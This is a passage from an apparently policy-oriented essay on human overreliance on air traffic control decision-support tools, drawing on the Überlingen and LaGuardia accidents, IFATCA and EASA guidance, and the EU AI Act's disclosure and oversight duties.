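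The BFU's reasoning about the notices is circular. It considers the controllers' failure to read them relatively insignificant, because the notices did not explain how the work would affect the equipment. But it also concludes that this lack of explanation "did not have any consequence", because the controllers had not read the notices. Correcting only one of these faults would not have helped, so the centre needed both a proper description of the effects and a way of making sure that controllers read it.

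The BFU listed neither fault among the causes. It regarded the conflict alert as an additional safety system that air traffic control must be able to do without, and considered the radar in fallback mode good enough for safe operations. It also did not find that the controller had been relying on the alert to find conflicts for him. Überlingen is therefore not an established case of overreliance.

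Staffing played a much clearer part. At about 21:15 the second controller went to rest in a lounge out of calling distance. This was against the official roster, but management had tolerated it for years. The remaining controller was responsible for the centre's entire airspace when a delayed Airbus unexpectedly had to land at Friedrichshafen. He had to guide it from a neighbouring workstation that used a different radio frequency and map scale. The BFU concluded that he noticed the other two aircraft too late because he was concentrating on the Airbus. Competing work drew his attention away from looking for conflicts, much as it did for participants in the simulator experiments, but here the investigators did not attribute this to trust in the software.

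Telephone problems made matters worse. The backup line was faulty, so the controller lost time trying to reach Friedrichshafen. The neighbouring control centre at Karlsruhe received its own conflict alert at 21:33:24, while there was still time to maintain separation. Its controllers tried to call Zurich eleven times but could not get through.

Both aircraft carried TCAS, an onboard system that coordinates with the other aircraft's equipment and instructs one crew to climb and the other to descend. Just as the controller finished telling the Tupolev crew to descend, TCAS instructed them to climb and the Boeing crew to descend. The Boeing crew followed TCAS and the Tupolev crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended. The controller did not know about the TCAS instructions because the equipment did not transmit them to the ground and he missed the Boeing crew's radio report. A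 simulation showed that the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had followed TCAS.

The BFU listed the late instruction and the Tupolev crew's manoeuvre against the TCAS advice as the immediate causes. It said the systemic causes were the incomplete and partly contradictory international rules on TCAS, and management's failure to keep the workstations staffed at night. It recommended that pilots obey TCAS even when a controller instructs them otherwise, and that Zurich have at least two controllers on active duty at all times.

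Two other recommendations concern the limits of the tools. The first was to adopt a maintenance procedure for telling controllers, in time for them to prepare, how the work will affect operations and which backups will remain. The second was to display an indication at the controller's own workstation whenever the conflict alert fails or is unavailable. This indication would have reached the controller even though he had not read the notices.

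### Limits that change during a shift

Controllers can learn from a manual or a training course how a tool works and what each mode leaves out, but not which mode it is in at a given moment. In Zurich the tools' limits changed at 21:13, again by 21:18 and again at 21:23, within the first few hours of a night shift. Even a controller who knew fallback mode perfectly would have needed someone to tell him exactly what the technicians had just disconnected.

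Controllers who knew the system was in fallback mode would still not have known which alerts were working. Besides the visual conflict alert, Zurich had a spoken one, which was off during the day and switched on at night. If the centre went into fallback mode because the main computer had failed, controllers lost both alerts. On the night of the accident the computer was still running in the background, so the spoken alert remained available, and a manual stating that fallback mode had no alerts would have been wrong.

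The spoken alert sounded only once, 32 seconds before the collision. It required no acknowledgement, and nobody in the control room noticed it. Noticing it would not have helped much by then, because the controller had already told the Tupolev to descend and could not yet see that the Boeing was descending too.

People also need to be told when a limit no longer applies. Technicians restored the direct telephone lines at 21:34:37, and the first of four calls, three from Karlsruhe and one from Friedrichshafen, arrived seven seconds later. The controller answered none of them. He was busy with the two aircraft and then with the Airbus, but the BFU thought it very probable that he also ignored the ringing because nobody had told him that the warning about the telephones, which had been correct ten minutes earlier, no longer applied.

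On 22 March 2026, an Air Canada Express jet hit a fire truck while landing at New York's LaGuardia airport, and both pilots died. The *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026) from the NTSB, the US accident investigation agency, describes how a controller cleared the truck and the vehicles following it to cross the runway when the jet was about a quarter of a mile away, then told the truck to stop several seconds later. The surface warning system was running at the time, and technicians had done its weekly maintenance the day before.

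The tower had a system called ASDE-X, which uses radar and other sensors to track aircraft and vehicles on the ground and warns controllers of possible collisions. It gave no alert. None of the seven emergency vehicles had a transponder, a device that identifies a vehicle to the system. They were standing close together, so their radar echoes kept merging and separating, and ASDE-X could not track them reliably. It displayed two targets instead of seven and did not predict a conflict with the jet.

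ASDE-X gave the controllers no warning, but it did warn the drivers through red lights in the taxiway, which it turns on when an aircraft is approaching the runway. The lights were on while the truck drove towards the runway. They went out about three seconds before the collision, roughly when they are designed to go out as an aircraft approaches the intersection.

The NTSB has published no finding that the controllers relied on ASDE-X or expected it to warn them, and its preliminary report does not cover what they had learned about vehicles without transponders. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said investigators needed to do more work to determine whether an alert could have prevented the crash. A statement of limits could have told controllers that ASDE-X may lose track of vehicles without transponders when they bunch together, but a controller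 would have had to remember this while handling two radio frequencies and an emergency elsewhere on the airport. In May 2025 the FAA had urged airports with systems like ASDE-X to fit transponders to their vehicles, which would largely remove the limit, so controllers would not need to remember it.

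## How a statement of limits becomes training and procedure

Better equipment can remove some of a tool's limits, such as the one at LaGuardia, but controllers have to know about the others and allow for them. Five things must happen before a statement of limits changes what a controller does. The developer finds out where the tool fails, and someone writes this down. The controller reads or hears it and understands the tool correctly. Perhaps months later, the controller recognises that one of the conditions described has arisen, and then checks the tool's advice or sets it aside.

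A failure at any of the five steps undoes the others. If each step succeeded 90% of the time, independently of the rest, all five would succeed 59% of the time (0.9 to the power of 5). Training that gave every controller a correct picture of the tool would raise this only to 66%. The steps aren't independent in practice, because a badly written warning is also harder to remember. Still, a centre can train its staff well and gain little if the other steps remain weak.

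### Where the chain can break

Developers know in general how machine-learning tools fail. For example, the data may be skewed, or the tool may receive a rare combination of inputs that the data did not cover. But Kirwan (2025) points out in *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, a paper for EUROCONTROL, that such lists of failures are generic. Developers have no way to predict when a particular failure is likely, given the type of tool, its data and its task. Researchers know even less about how people and these tools fail together, and Kirwan suggests studying this in simulations lasting months.

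Conventional software can also fail in ways its owners didn't expect. In August 2023, a system at the British provider NATS shut down because one flight plan's route included two different waypoints with the same designator. Controllers had to process flight plans by hand, and airlines cancelled about 2,000 flights, according to IFATCA's *System-Based Licence Policy Review* (2025). A statement of limits could have included this failure only if someone had thought of it first. Controllers can help developers think of such cases, but IFATCA complains in *ATCO skills with the use of Artificial Intelligence and legal liability* (2025) that developers often involve them only when a tool reaches the simulator or final validation.

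A developer may describe a failure in terms that controllers can't use. "Accuracy declines on inputs unlike the training data" may be true, but a controller needs to know that the tool is unreliable when pilots are flying around storms. IFATCA asks whether controllers should learn about overfitting and other technical problems of machine learning, and notes that controllers do not want training in how to program the tool. A software update can also make a statement of limits out of date.

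A clear statement of limits doesn't help someone who hasn't read it, as in Zurich. Those who have read it may still not recognize a wrong answer on the screen. Experience with manual work helps, because a controller can compare the tool's advice with what they would have done. Kirwan worries that future pilots who have never worked without AI will be unable to make this comparison, and the same would apply to controllers.

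Next, the controller has to recognise the condition during a shift. Some conditions give no sign, such as a wind forecast that is available but inaccurate. Others develop so slowly that there is no obvious moment to start checking.

Finally, the controller needs the time, information and authority to act. Pham, Ali and colleagues argue in *Human-AI Hybrid Paradigm for Collaborative Air Traffic Management Systems* that a controller must be able to accept, reject or modify a rerouting that the AI suggests. A tool's design can weaken that power. Kirwan describes a prototype assistant for control towers that proposes changes to the order of landings and take-offs. If the controller does nothing, the change takes effect automatically, so a controller who doubts the advice but is too busy to respond accepts it by default.

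### What a good statement contains

A good statement of limits covers the tool's intended role, its operating conditions, the inputs it lacks, the ways it is known to fail, who decides, and what to do when the tool degrades. Here is a short example for an invented tool that proposes ways to resolve conflicts between aircraft.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Intended role | For each conflict that the conflict probe predicts 5 to 20 minutes ahead, the tool proposes one change of heading or altitude. It does not search for conflicts. |
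| Operating conditions | Use the tool above 29,000 feet and with no more than 18 aircraft in the sector. We have not tested it outside these conditions. |
| Missing inputs | The tool has no data on storms, on clearances that you have given but not yet entered, or on what pilots are about to request. |
| Known failures | When pilots are avoiding storms, about 1 proposal in 5 is wrong, usually because it would take an aircraft into a storm or into the path of another aircraft avoiding one. In other weather, about 1 in 100 is wrong, and we have found no pattern. |
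| Who decides | You do, and you may refuse any proposal without giving a reason. When the supervisor has declared storm conditions, check each proposal against the weather display and nearby traffic before accepting it. |
| Degraded operation | If the tool's panel turns grey, the tool has stopped receiving flight-plan updates. Ignore its proposals, resolve conflicts by hand and tell the supervisor, who will limit the traffic entering your sector. |

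The line on missing inputs may be the most useful, because controllers can use it to work out failures that nobody has listed. For example, it gives them a reason to distrust a proposal that appears just after a colleague has cleared another aircraft by radio. The developer also admits to finding no pattern in the errors that occur in ordinary weather. Without this admission, controllers might take the storm warning to mean that the tool is safe the rest of the time.

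The storm rule turns a fact about the tool into a procedure. The supervisor announces when the rule takes effect and when it ends, so a busy controller does not have to judge when a few rain showers have become a storm. Announcing the end matters too; in Zurich, nobody told the controller that the telephones were working again.

The statement deliberately leaves out how the software calculates its proposals, because knowing this would rarely help a controller spot a bad one. It also leaves out general advice to "remain vigilant", which gives the controller nothing specific to do.

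### A specific warning compared with a general one

Suppose the tool makes 1,000 proposals, 100 of them in storms and 900 in other weather. Twenty of the storm proposals are wrong, and so are nine of the others. Assume for now that a check always reveals an error. A controller who follows the storm rule checks only the 100 storm proposals and finds 20 of the 29 errors.

A controller who has heard only that the tool is sometimes wrong has no reason to check one proposal rather than another. If 29 in every 1,000 proposals are wrong, checking 100 at random would reveal about 3 errors, and finding 20 would require checking about 690.

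The specific warning is still better even if controllers apply it badly. A controller who recognises only half of the storm cases makes 50 checks and finds 10 errors, whereas 50 random checks would find one or two. If the controller also hurries the checks and misses half of those errors, the total falls to 5.

The storm rule misses the other nine errors, which occur in ordinary weather. Suppose the controller used to check three proposals in ten, whatever the weather. Those 300 checks caught an average of 8.7 errors, 6 in storms and 2.7 in ordinary weather. Checking only in storms catches 20 errors with a third of the checks, but it also misses any type of failure that the developer has not yet discovered, unless it occurs in a storm. The centre could have someone check another 100 proposals at random in ordinary weather. This would catch only one more error on average, but it would give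 the centre some chance of noticing a new problem.

The controller could also refuse all the tool's advice in storms. That would avoid the 20 errors but discard 80 correct proposals, just when help is most welcome.

Checking also takes time. At 15 seconds each, 100 checks take only 25 minutes in total, but they all fall during storms, when controllers are busiest. Unless the centre reduces traffic or adds a second controller, controllers may not have time to follow the rule.

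### What IFATCA and EUROCONTROL ask of training

In the *Review of Automation Policies* (2024), IFATCA's committees recommended that controllers train for automation failure and fallback procedures at least once a year. They also recommended thorough training in AI systems so that controllers can handle all traffic situations, including emergencies and system failures. IFATCA has since adopted the wording on AI. Its training policy also treats controllers' preparation for a new system as a major factor in how much traffic they can safely handle until all of them have enough experience with it.

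One proposal in the 2024 review seems unwise. The committees wanted to delete a sentence requiring that controllers be trained in the human factors of automation before they use new equipment, because another policy already covered human factors. That policy only requires developers to consider human factors in general, although the committees read "developing" as including training. The sentence they wanted to delete was a more direct instruction to teach controllers about problems such as complacency.

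In its 2025 paper on skills and liability, IFATCA adds that controllers should learn to recognise and validate an AI system's judgements and to correct its mistakes. It says they currently receive no formal training in AI. Controllers do learn the principles of radar, formally and on the job, though they don't need to be able to build one. They probably need a similar level of knowledge about AI.

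Someone also has to settle what the statement of limits says about who decides before anyone can teach it. In IFATCA's *Report of the Joint Cognitive Human Machine System Group (JCHMS)* (2025), a working group asks everyone involved in designing and introducing a system to discuss whether the AI or the controller is in control. If they postpone that discussion, instructors will have to guess what to teach about who is in control.

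Kirwan's requirements are 165 questions for design teams, in eight areas. Some directly concern training, such as whether users learn how the AI fails and how to verify its results, and whether they have seen it give incorrect advice in a simulator. Kirwan's preprint of the same paper (January 2025) also includes a question on whether users have learned to recognise unsafe operating conditions and respond to them. To train controllers on the figure of one wrong storm proposal in five, a simulator session could show them several wrong proposals that look reasonable.

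These questions are not binding, and the ones about training are the least tested. Design teams applied the full set to three prototypes, two for cockpits and one for a control tower, and found it useful. But the prototypes were mostly too early in development for the teams to answer the questions on competence and training. The pilots and controllers who tried the prototypes said they would want specialised training, which is a reason to provide it but does not show that it would work.

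Kirwan does not expect training to make up for bad design. If designers ignore the user until late in a project, training is the only major thing left to improve, which Kirwan calls a poor strategy. Kirwan also doubts that training can easily cure complacency or automation bias. The FAA's *Air Traffic Control Decision Support Tool Design and Implementation Handbook* (Woroch and Zingale, 2019) covers both design and user training, which seems the right combination.

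### Keeping the skill to work without the tool

A controller can reject a tool's advice only if they can do the work themselves. Suppose a controller without a resolution tool resolves 20 conflicts per shift and works 200 shifts a year, which makes 4,000 conflicts a year. If a tool takes over this work and the controller practises only on an annual refresher day with 40 conflicts, they get 1% as much practice. The refresher may be more demanding than ordinary work, but the controller could still be out of practice eleven months later.

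IFATCA calls this loss of skill proficiency decay and recommends simulator training and manual exercises to prevent it. It also wants controllers to be able to recognise faulty equipment and to have a way to disable automation when it fails. The International Civil Aviation Organization's competency framework, which IFATCA quotes, sets a broader standard in which controllers should detect that a system has degraded, assess the effect, follow the prescribed procedure and, if there is none, find a solution. The last step covers failures that no statement of limits has foreseen, so training only on the listed ones would not be enough.

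Controllers can also keep their skills by using the tool less. Those who tried the tower assistant in Kirwan's paper said they would probably use it when their workload was high, partly to avoid losing their skills. This would give them practice on quiet shifts, but they would then rely on the assistant mostly when they have the least time to check it.

If a provider doesn't supply the necessary training and controllers' skills decline, IFATCA wants the provider to reduce the amount and complexity of traffic after a failure to what controllers can still handle. That is sensible, but reducing traffic takes time, and the controller must keep handling the aircraft already in the air. Suppose that a sector contains 20 aircraft, each of which takes 15 minutes to cross it, and that a controller can handle 15 without the tool. Every three minutes, four aircraft enter and four leave. If the tool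 fails and the supervisor halves the number entering, the sector takes seven and a half minutes to get down to 15 aircraft. If the controller's skill has declined and the limit is now 12, it takes 12 minutes.

When the tool fails, controllers may have more traffic than they can handle without it, and conflicts that were ten minutes away become urgent. The centre therefore has to decide beforehand how much traffic to accept while the tool is working. If it uses all the extra capacity the tool provides, even a perfect fallback procedure will start too late.

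### The right to refuse, and who gets the blame

IFATCA argues that controllers should be free not to use an AI tool as long as it is unclear who would be liable for its errors. This right is broader than the right to refuse one piece of advice. A provider that has based its staffing on the tool would find this hard to accept, but the unclear liability is a real problem.

Under IFATCA's policy, a controller should not be liable when an automated resolution advisory leads to a loss of separation. According to the 2025 paper, a controller who ignores an advisory, convinced that it is wrong, and then loses separation would most likely be liable in practice. A controller protected for following advice but not for ignoring it would have a personal reason to follow doubtful advice. IFATCA's policy is not law, and national legal systems decide who is responsible. But if the policy became law in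 this form, it could encourage the commission errors that a statement of limits is meant to prevent. Protecting controllers who refuse advice in good faith would remove this incentive.

Kirwan describes a similar double bind. After an accident, a court might ask a controller who followed faulty advice why they did not recognise the fault, or ask one who rejected advice why they had not followed it. Aviation's principle of Just Culture, under which organisations learn from honest mistakes and reserve punishment for recklessness or intent to harm, offers some protection. Kirwan thinks the risk of prosecution could still lead unions to oppose AI tools.

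A statement of limits can make it easier to blame the controller. Once the developer has disclosed the storm problem, a controller who accepts a bad proposal can no longer say that nobody knew, because an investigator can point to the page. A provider could exploit this by writing that "the controller must verify all advice". That sentence would cover all 29 errors in the example, but obeying it would take 1,000 checks, or more than four hours at 15 seconds each. Managers would know that controllers could not do this on top of their other work, yet every error that got through would count as the controller's failure to follow instructions.

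IFATCA's *Report of the Joint Cognitive Human Machines System working group (JCHMS WG)* (2026) argues that controllers cannot reasonably be held fully accountable for the errors of opaque or poorly integrated automation. It says responsibility should reflect who had control and knowledge, including designers, manufacturers, regulators and providers. IFATCA represents controllers and wants to limit their liability, but the argument is sound, because blaming someone who could not have caught an error does nothing to prevent the next one.

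This suggests testing each duty in a statement by asking whether the controller has the information, time and authority to carry it out. The storm rule passes if controllers have a weather display and the centre reduces traffic. A duty to notice missing flight-plan updates would fail if the panel did not turn grey. The provider would then have to fix the display or accept responsibility for the risk.

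The objection does not justify keeping limits secret, because the tool would still fail and controllers would be less likely to notice. A written limit can also help a controller after an incident, because it shows that the provider knew about the problem and supports a controller who rejected the tool's advice in one of the listed conditions.

How an organisation assigns blame also affects whether it can keep the statement accurate. Many new failures will first appear during ordinary shifts, when a controller accepts bad advice and notices in time. If that controller expects to get into trouble for reporting it, the developer may never learn of the failure and add it to the statement. Kirwan asks design teams whether they will have logs to analyse after a failure. The developer could see from logs which proposal the controller accepted, but would still need to ask the controller why it had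 looked right.

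## What European law and aviation rules require operators to be told

European law makes some disclosure of a tool's limits compulsory. The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) requires developers of high-risk AI systems to tell buyers what the systems are for and where they may fail, and it mentions automation bias by name. Few of these duties bind air traffic control directly, however. Most will arrive, if at all, through aviation rules that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA, has not finished writing. (The FAA is outside this system; US federal agencies follow a White House memorandum, M-25-21.)

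### Four duties in the AI Act

The Act distinguishes a system's provider, which develops it, from its deployer, which uses it professionally. An air traffic service that buys a conflict probe is the deployer. Because people in aviation also call such services providers, "developer" is a clearer word for the Act's provider.

Article 13 comes closest to requiring a statement of limits. The developer must supply instructions that give the system's intended purpose, its level of accuracy, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy or lead to risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. In the earlier example, a tool misses 1 conflict in 1,000 overall but 1 in 25 when the winds are badly forecast. A developer who knew that bad wind forecasts raised the miss rate could not comply by giving only the overall rate.

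These instructions are for the deployer, and Article 13 doesn't require anyone to show them to a controller. At Zurich, neither night-shift controller had read the notices.

Article 14 requires the developer to deliver the system in a form that lets the people overseeing it understand its capacities and limitations, notice anomalies, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The developer must also enable them to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely automatically or too much on the output, which the Act calls automation bias. Article 14 specifically mentions systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions, as decision-support tools do. But its wording fits commission errors better than omission errors, because a lawyer could argue that an empty alert list isn't an output, even though controllers treat it as one.

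Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the instructions for use, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For a controller, support would have to include enough time to check the system's output.

Article 4, on AI literacy, is the broadest of the four because it isn't limited to high-risk systems. From February 2025 it required developers and deployers to ensure, as best they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced this with a duty to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy". Nobody has to guarantee a specific level of literacy in any individual, so a deployer no longer has to show that its training worked. Legislators justified the change by citing the burden on companies, particularly small ones. The measures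 must still take account of people's training and the context in which they use the system, so a generic online course might not be enough for controllers.

The 2026 regulation postponed Articles 13, 14 and 26 without changing their wording. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the laws in Annex I. The European Union attributed the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

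### How much of this binds air traffic control

Articles 13, 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act apply only to high-risk systems, and air traffic tools don't fit easily into Annex I or Annex III, which are used to classify them. Annex III's entry for critical infrastructure covers safety components in digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but doesn't mention air traffic.

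The Act's full set of high-risk duties applies to products under the laws in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices. For high-risk AI in products under Section B, the amended Article 2(2) applies only the classification rule, a new article on testing in real conditions, and Articles 102 to 112, which mostly amend other laws or deal with transition. Some provisions on supervised test environments can also apply later. Articles 4, 13, 14 and 26 therefore do not apply to Section B products.

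Section B lists the EU's main aviation safety regulation, 2018/1139, but only as far as it concerns the design, production and marketing of unmanned aircraft and their equipment. The 2026 amendments didn't change that. A conflict probe is not a drone, so it probably isn't a high-risk system under either annex. Articles 13, 14 and 26 wouldn't bind it directly even if Section B covered all of aviation. Article 4 does bind it if the tool is outside the high-risk category. Its duty is probably the only one that applies directly to an air traffic service, and legislators have just weakened it.

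The AI Act's requirements also reach aviation indirectly, through Article 108, which amends the aviation regulation. When the European Commission adopts aviation rules on AI systems that are safety components, it must take into account the requirements in Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act (Chapter III, Section 2). In its *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023), EASA expected this to affect future rules on airworthiness, air traffic management and unmanned aircraft. Article 108 has applied since 27 July 2026.

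The 2026 regulation also extended this duty to other parts of the aviation regulation, including Articles 50 and 53, which empower the Commission to make rules on air traffic controllers and on their training and testing. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* points out that most coverage of the 2026 regulation omits its changes to aviation law. The legislators called the extension a technical correction, but it matters for overreliance. Without it, the Commission would have had to consider the AI Act when regulating controllers' equipment but not their training.

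| Duty | Who owes it | How it reaches air traffic control | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 4: AI literacy | Developer and deployer | Probably directly | February 2025, weaker since 27 July 2026 |
| Article 13: instructions with limits | Developer | Commission must take it into account in aviation rules | No date for the rules |
| Article 14: oversight and awareness of automation bias | Developer | Commission must take it into account in aviation rules | No date for the rules |
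| Article 26: competent, trained and supported overseers | Deployer | Not required, though aviation rules may contain something similar | No date |

"Take into account" is a weak instruction. The same 2026 regulation requires the Commission to ensure that its rules for machinery reflect the corresponding AI requirements and apply by 2 August 2028, but aviation has no such deadline. The European Union states in an introductory paragraph on testing that sectoral laws will "in due course" incorporate requirements corresponding to Articles 8 to 15, but such paragraphs help courts interpret a law and create no duty themselves.

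The omission of Article 26 is more serious because the AI Act requires the Commission to consider what a developer must tell an air traffic service, but not whether the service gives its controllers the training, authority and support to use that information. Aviation's own rules could fill this gap. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for the rulemaking task, lists the regulations on controller licensing and air traffic services among those to amend.

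The definition of a safety component also leaves room for argument. The amended Act includes AI whose failure would endanger health and safety, and excludes AI used only for non-safety aspects of efficiency or user assistance. A conflict probe clearly qualifies. A flow management tool is harder to classify because its failure might send too many aircraft into a sector, which a controller would then have to sort out. A developer could argue that the controller prevents any danger and that the tool only serves efficiency. That would make confidence in the controller a reason not to regulate the tool, even though the tool may make the controller a less reliable backup.

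### EASA's levels and its first proposal

On 10 November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, a draft for public comment. EASA describes it as detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* calls it the first comprehensive attempt at a regulatory framework for AI across all of aviation.

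The proposal classifies AI systems by their relationship with the user, on a scale of four levels that EASA (2026) describes in a paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. At Level 0, AI gathers and analyses information without any link to a decision. At Level 1, it helps a person obtain information, analyse it or decide. A machine-learning conflict probe would belong here, as would a tool that only recommends a change of heading. At Level 2, the system makes decisions or acts automatically under human oversight. The prototype tower assistant whose proposals take effect unless the controller objects would probably be at this level. Level 3 systems operate with limited or no human intervention in real time.

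NPA 2025-07 covers Levels 1 and 2, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. It deals with systems that learn from data, and EASA plans to add generative AI, reinforcement learning (in which software learns by trial and error) and knowledge-based systems later. A collision warning that runs on hand-written rules would therefore be outside the proposal, even though controllers can rely on it too much in the same way.

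The levels measure how much authority a system has, which is a poor guide to overreliance. In the example of the two crossing airliners, the probe had no authority, yet the controller still missed the conflict because the alert list was empty. If regulators asked for much less evidence at Level 1, they would rely most on the human check where nobody had tested it. EASA does not rely on the level alone, and wants the amount of evidence to match both the safety risk and "the degree of reliance placed on the AI-based system".

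Under the explanation theme of EASA's framework, users should receive the information they need to understand a system's intended function, limitations, assumptions and outputs, with as much explanation as suits the situation. A controller with two minutes to prevent a collision can use less explanation than a traffic manager planning the afternoon. EASA also states that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". Under the human factors theme, the human must have a clear and workable role, with training, alerts, and ways to override the system and recover.

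EASA used to cover overreliance in its ethics assessment. In *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, Waller, the agency's representative in Southeast Asia, shows it moving to human factors and links the reworked assessment to the AI Act's articles on risk management, data, transparency and human oversight. The move seems right because a developer could answer an ethical objective about overreliance with a written argument, whereas human-factors specialists would normally expect to see how people behave with the tool.

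### What an applicant would have to show

An applicant, usually the developer or the organisation that wants to use the system, would need evidence that the system performs its intended function safely within its declared operational domain, the conditions for which it is approved. The evidence would cover how the developer selected and labelled the data, whether the data represent real operations, and how robust the system is. EASA suggests that authorities also ask what the system should not be used for, whether the tests include abnormal and rare cases, and how the organisation will detect misuse or declining performance later.

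EASA suggests asking whether the expected human role is "realistic in normal and abnormal operations". That question could do more to prevent overreliance than any warning in a manual, depending on what answers authorities accept. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 proposals from a tool are wrong, and the safety assessment assumes controllers will catch 9 of them and miss 1. If controllers catch only 3, they miss 7, which is seven times as many as the assessment assumed, even though every figure about the software is correct.

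EASA also suggests that some AI tools used by approved organisations may not need formal qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies their output. This is reasonable if the verification happens, but controllers may not have time to check every proposal. Authorities should ask for measurements of how reliably people check the output before they relax requirements for the software on that basis.

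### Where the proposals stand

AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that the public had three months to comment on NPA 2025-07. The comment period closed in March 2026. In September, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA's rulemaking system still listed the proposal as awaiting responses to those comments, so the specifications remained a draft.

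A second proposal, planned for 2026, is supposed to build the general framework into the rules for each part of aviation. It matters more to controllers than the first, because it could settle who must train them on a new AI tool and what they must be able to do afterwards. In the September conference paper, EASA lists the first proposal among its recent work, but not the second.

EASA also publishes concept papers, which offer guidance ahead of the rules. Issue 02, from March 2024, covers Levels 1 and 2. EASA intended the rulemaking task to turn this guidance into general rules and accepted ways of complying with them. It released a draft of Issue 03 on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. In September, it still called the issue proposed.

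The draft adds Level 3, at which the user may be "not present during the operation" (EASA, 2026). Telling operators about a system's limits can't be much of a safeguard at this level. The developer would have to make the system recognise conditions it can't handle and respond safely without help.

### How to tell whether a controller is aware of automation bias

If Article 14's provision on awareness were applied to air traffic control with its wording unchanged, an inspector would have to judge whether a tool enables controllers to remain aware of automation bias. The easiest evidence to collect is a training record or a quiz. But a controller can define automation bias correctly in a classroom and later trust an empty alert list without checking. The word "remain" suggests that a single course isn't enough.

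Asking controllers whether they rely too much on the tool isn't much better, because those who have stopped checking see fewer of its mistakes. Rovira and Parasuraman's experiment suggested that even noticing mistakes may not protect people. Experiments can test whether teaching people about automation bias changes what they do.

A better test would be to plant errors in a simulator and count how many the controller catches. Judging an individual this way would take several errors. Suppose a good checker catches 90% of the tool's errors and a poor one 50%. With a single planted error, half of the poor checkers would pass. With ten errors and a pass mark of eight, about 93% of the good checkers would pass and only 5% of the poor ones. But ten errors in one session would make the tool look unreliable, and controllers would probably check more than they do at work, so the test would measure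 how they behave with a bad tool.

Testing a group avoids most of this. If 50 controllers each work a long, ordinary session with one planted error, and half of them miss it, the centre can be fairly confident that the true detection rate is between 36% and 64%, far below 90%. A second group working the same traffic without the tool would show whether the tool caused the problem. The centre still couldn't tell which individuals were checking too little, but it wouldn't need to, because Article 14 requires the developer to supply a system that enables people to stay aware. If half the controllers miss an error that nearly all of them would have found unaided, the system and the training that comes with it have failed, regardless of how the controllers answered the quiz.

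The inspector would also have to decide whom to test. Article 14 refers to the persons responsible for human oversight, but *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes air traffic control as the work of teams, with supervisors who monitor the traffic at a higher level. A planning controller may look at the probe's alerts while a colleague talks to the pilots, and each may assume the other is checking the radar. Both could know about automation bias and still leave the same pair of aircraft unchecked. A simulator test should therefore use the normal sector team.

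### Is awareness the right thing to require?

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, the legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier (2025) argue that the Act focuses too much on developers and so doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. They also see difficulties in enforcing a duty to enable awareness of the bias, and question whether the law should regulate the risk directly instead. They propose that the technical standards under the Act refer to the current state of research on automation bias.

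Their point about context has some force in air traffic control. A developer who explains automation bias clearly may still have no say in how many aircraft a controller handles, how long the shift lasts or whether a second controller is on a break. In the simulator experiments, other work drew attention away from monitoring.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that overseers be able to detect anomalies and override the output, in addition to being aware of the risk of overreliance. The oversight measures must also suit the context of use. Under Article 9, developers must reduce foreseeable risks through design as far as technically feasible, control those that remain, inform deployers and, where appropriate, train them. Overreliance on a decision-support tool is plainly foreseeable, so a developer who only warned about it would struggle to show compliance. Deployers have their own duties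 under Article 26.

For most high-risk systems this answers a good part of the critique, although a regulator would still need some measure of whether the bias had gone down. Only part of the reply applies to air traffic control. Articles 9 and 14 are among the requirements that the Commission must take into account, so the argument about design still applies. Those requirements don't include Article 26, which would cover staffing, workload and time. EASA is free to propose an equivalent. For example, it could require an air traffic service that wants to raise the number of aircraft per controller because of a new tool to show first that its sector teams still catch the tool's errors at the higher number.

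## Experiments that told operators when and why an aid fails

Article 14 of the AI Act rests on the idea that people who understand a system's limits will rely on it more sensibly. Psychologists have tested versions of that idea by telling some participants about an aid's weaknesses before they start work. The results depend a good deal on what participants hear.

### An explanation can raise trust in a bad aid

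Dzindolet and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, ran three studies with students at Cameron University in Oklahoma. The students used an automated aid to help them decide whether slides of terrain at Fort Sill, an army base, showed a camouflaged soldier. At first they considered the aid trustworthy and reliable, but after seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted it even when it was reliable.

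Students who received an explanation of why the aid might err trusted and relied on it more, even when that trust was unwarranted.

The proposed reason is that many people at first expect automation to work perfectly, so an obvious mistake shocks them and they conclude that the aid is no good. Explaining why the aid can fail makes the mistake less shocking. For example, students who know that the software can mistake a shadow for a human outline can attribute a wrong answer to shadows and keep trusting its other answers.

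But explaining why an aid fails doesn't tell operators how often it fails. "It sometimes mistakes shadows for people" is true of an aid that does so on one slide in 200 and of one that does so on every fifth slide. The explanation therefore tends to raise trust in both, which corrects disuse of the reliable aid but worsens overreliance on the unreliable one.

This may be mostly a good thing for a tool as reliable as a conflict probe, because controllers should not abandon a probe that catches 999 conflicts in 1,000 after seeing one miss. However, the students' trust had fallen because they saw the aid fail, and most controllers rarely see their probe fail. If a controller still trusts the probe, an explanation has no lost trust to restore, and it might even make the controller more careful. The experiments don't show whether it would, because they tested students searching for soldiers on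 slides.

### Fewer wrong acceptances, or just fewer acceptances

A warning can reduce overreliance by helping people tell good advice from bad, or by making them accept less advice overall. The following invented figures are for a tool that makes 1,000 proposals, 100 of them wrong.

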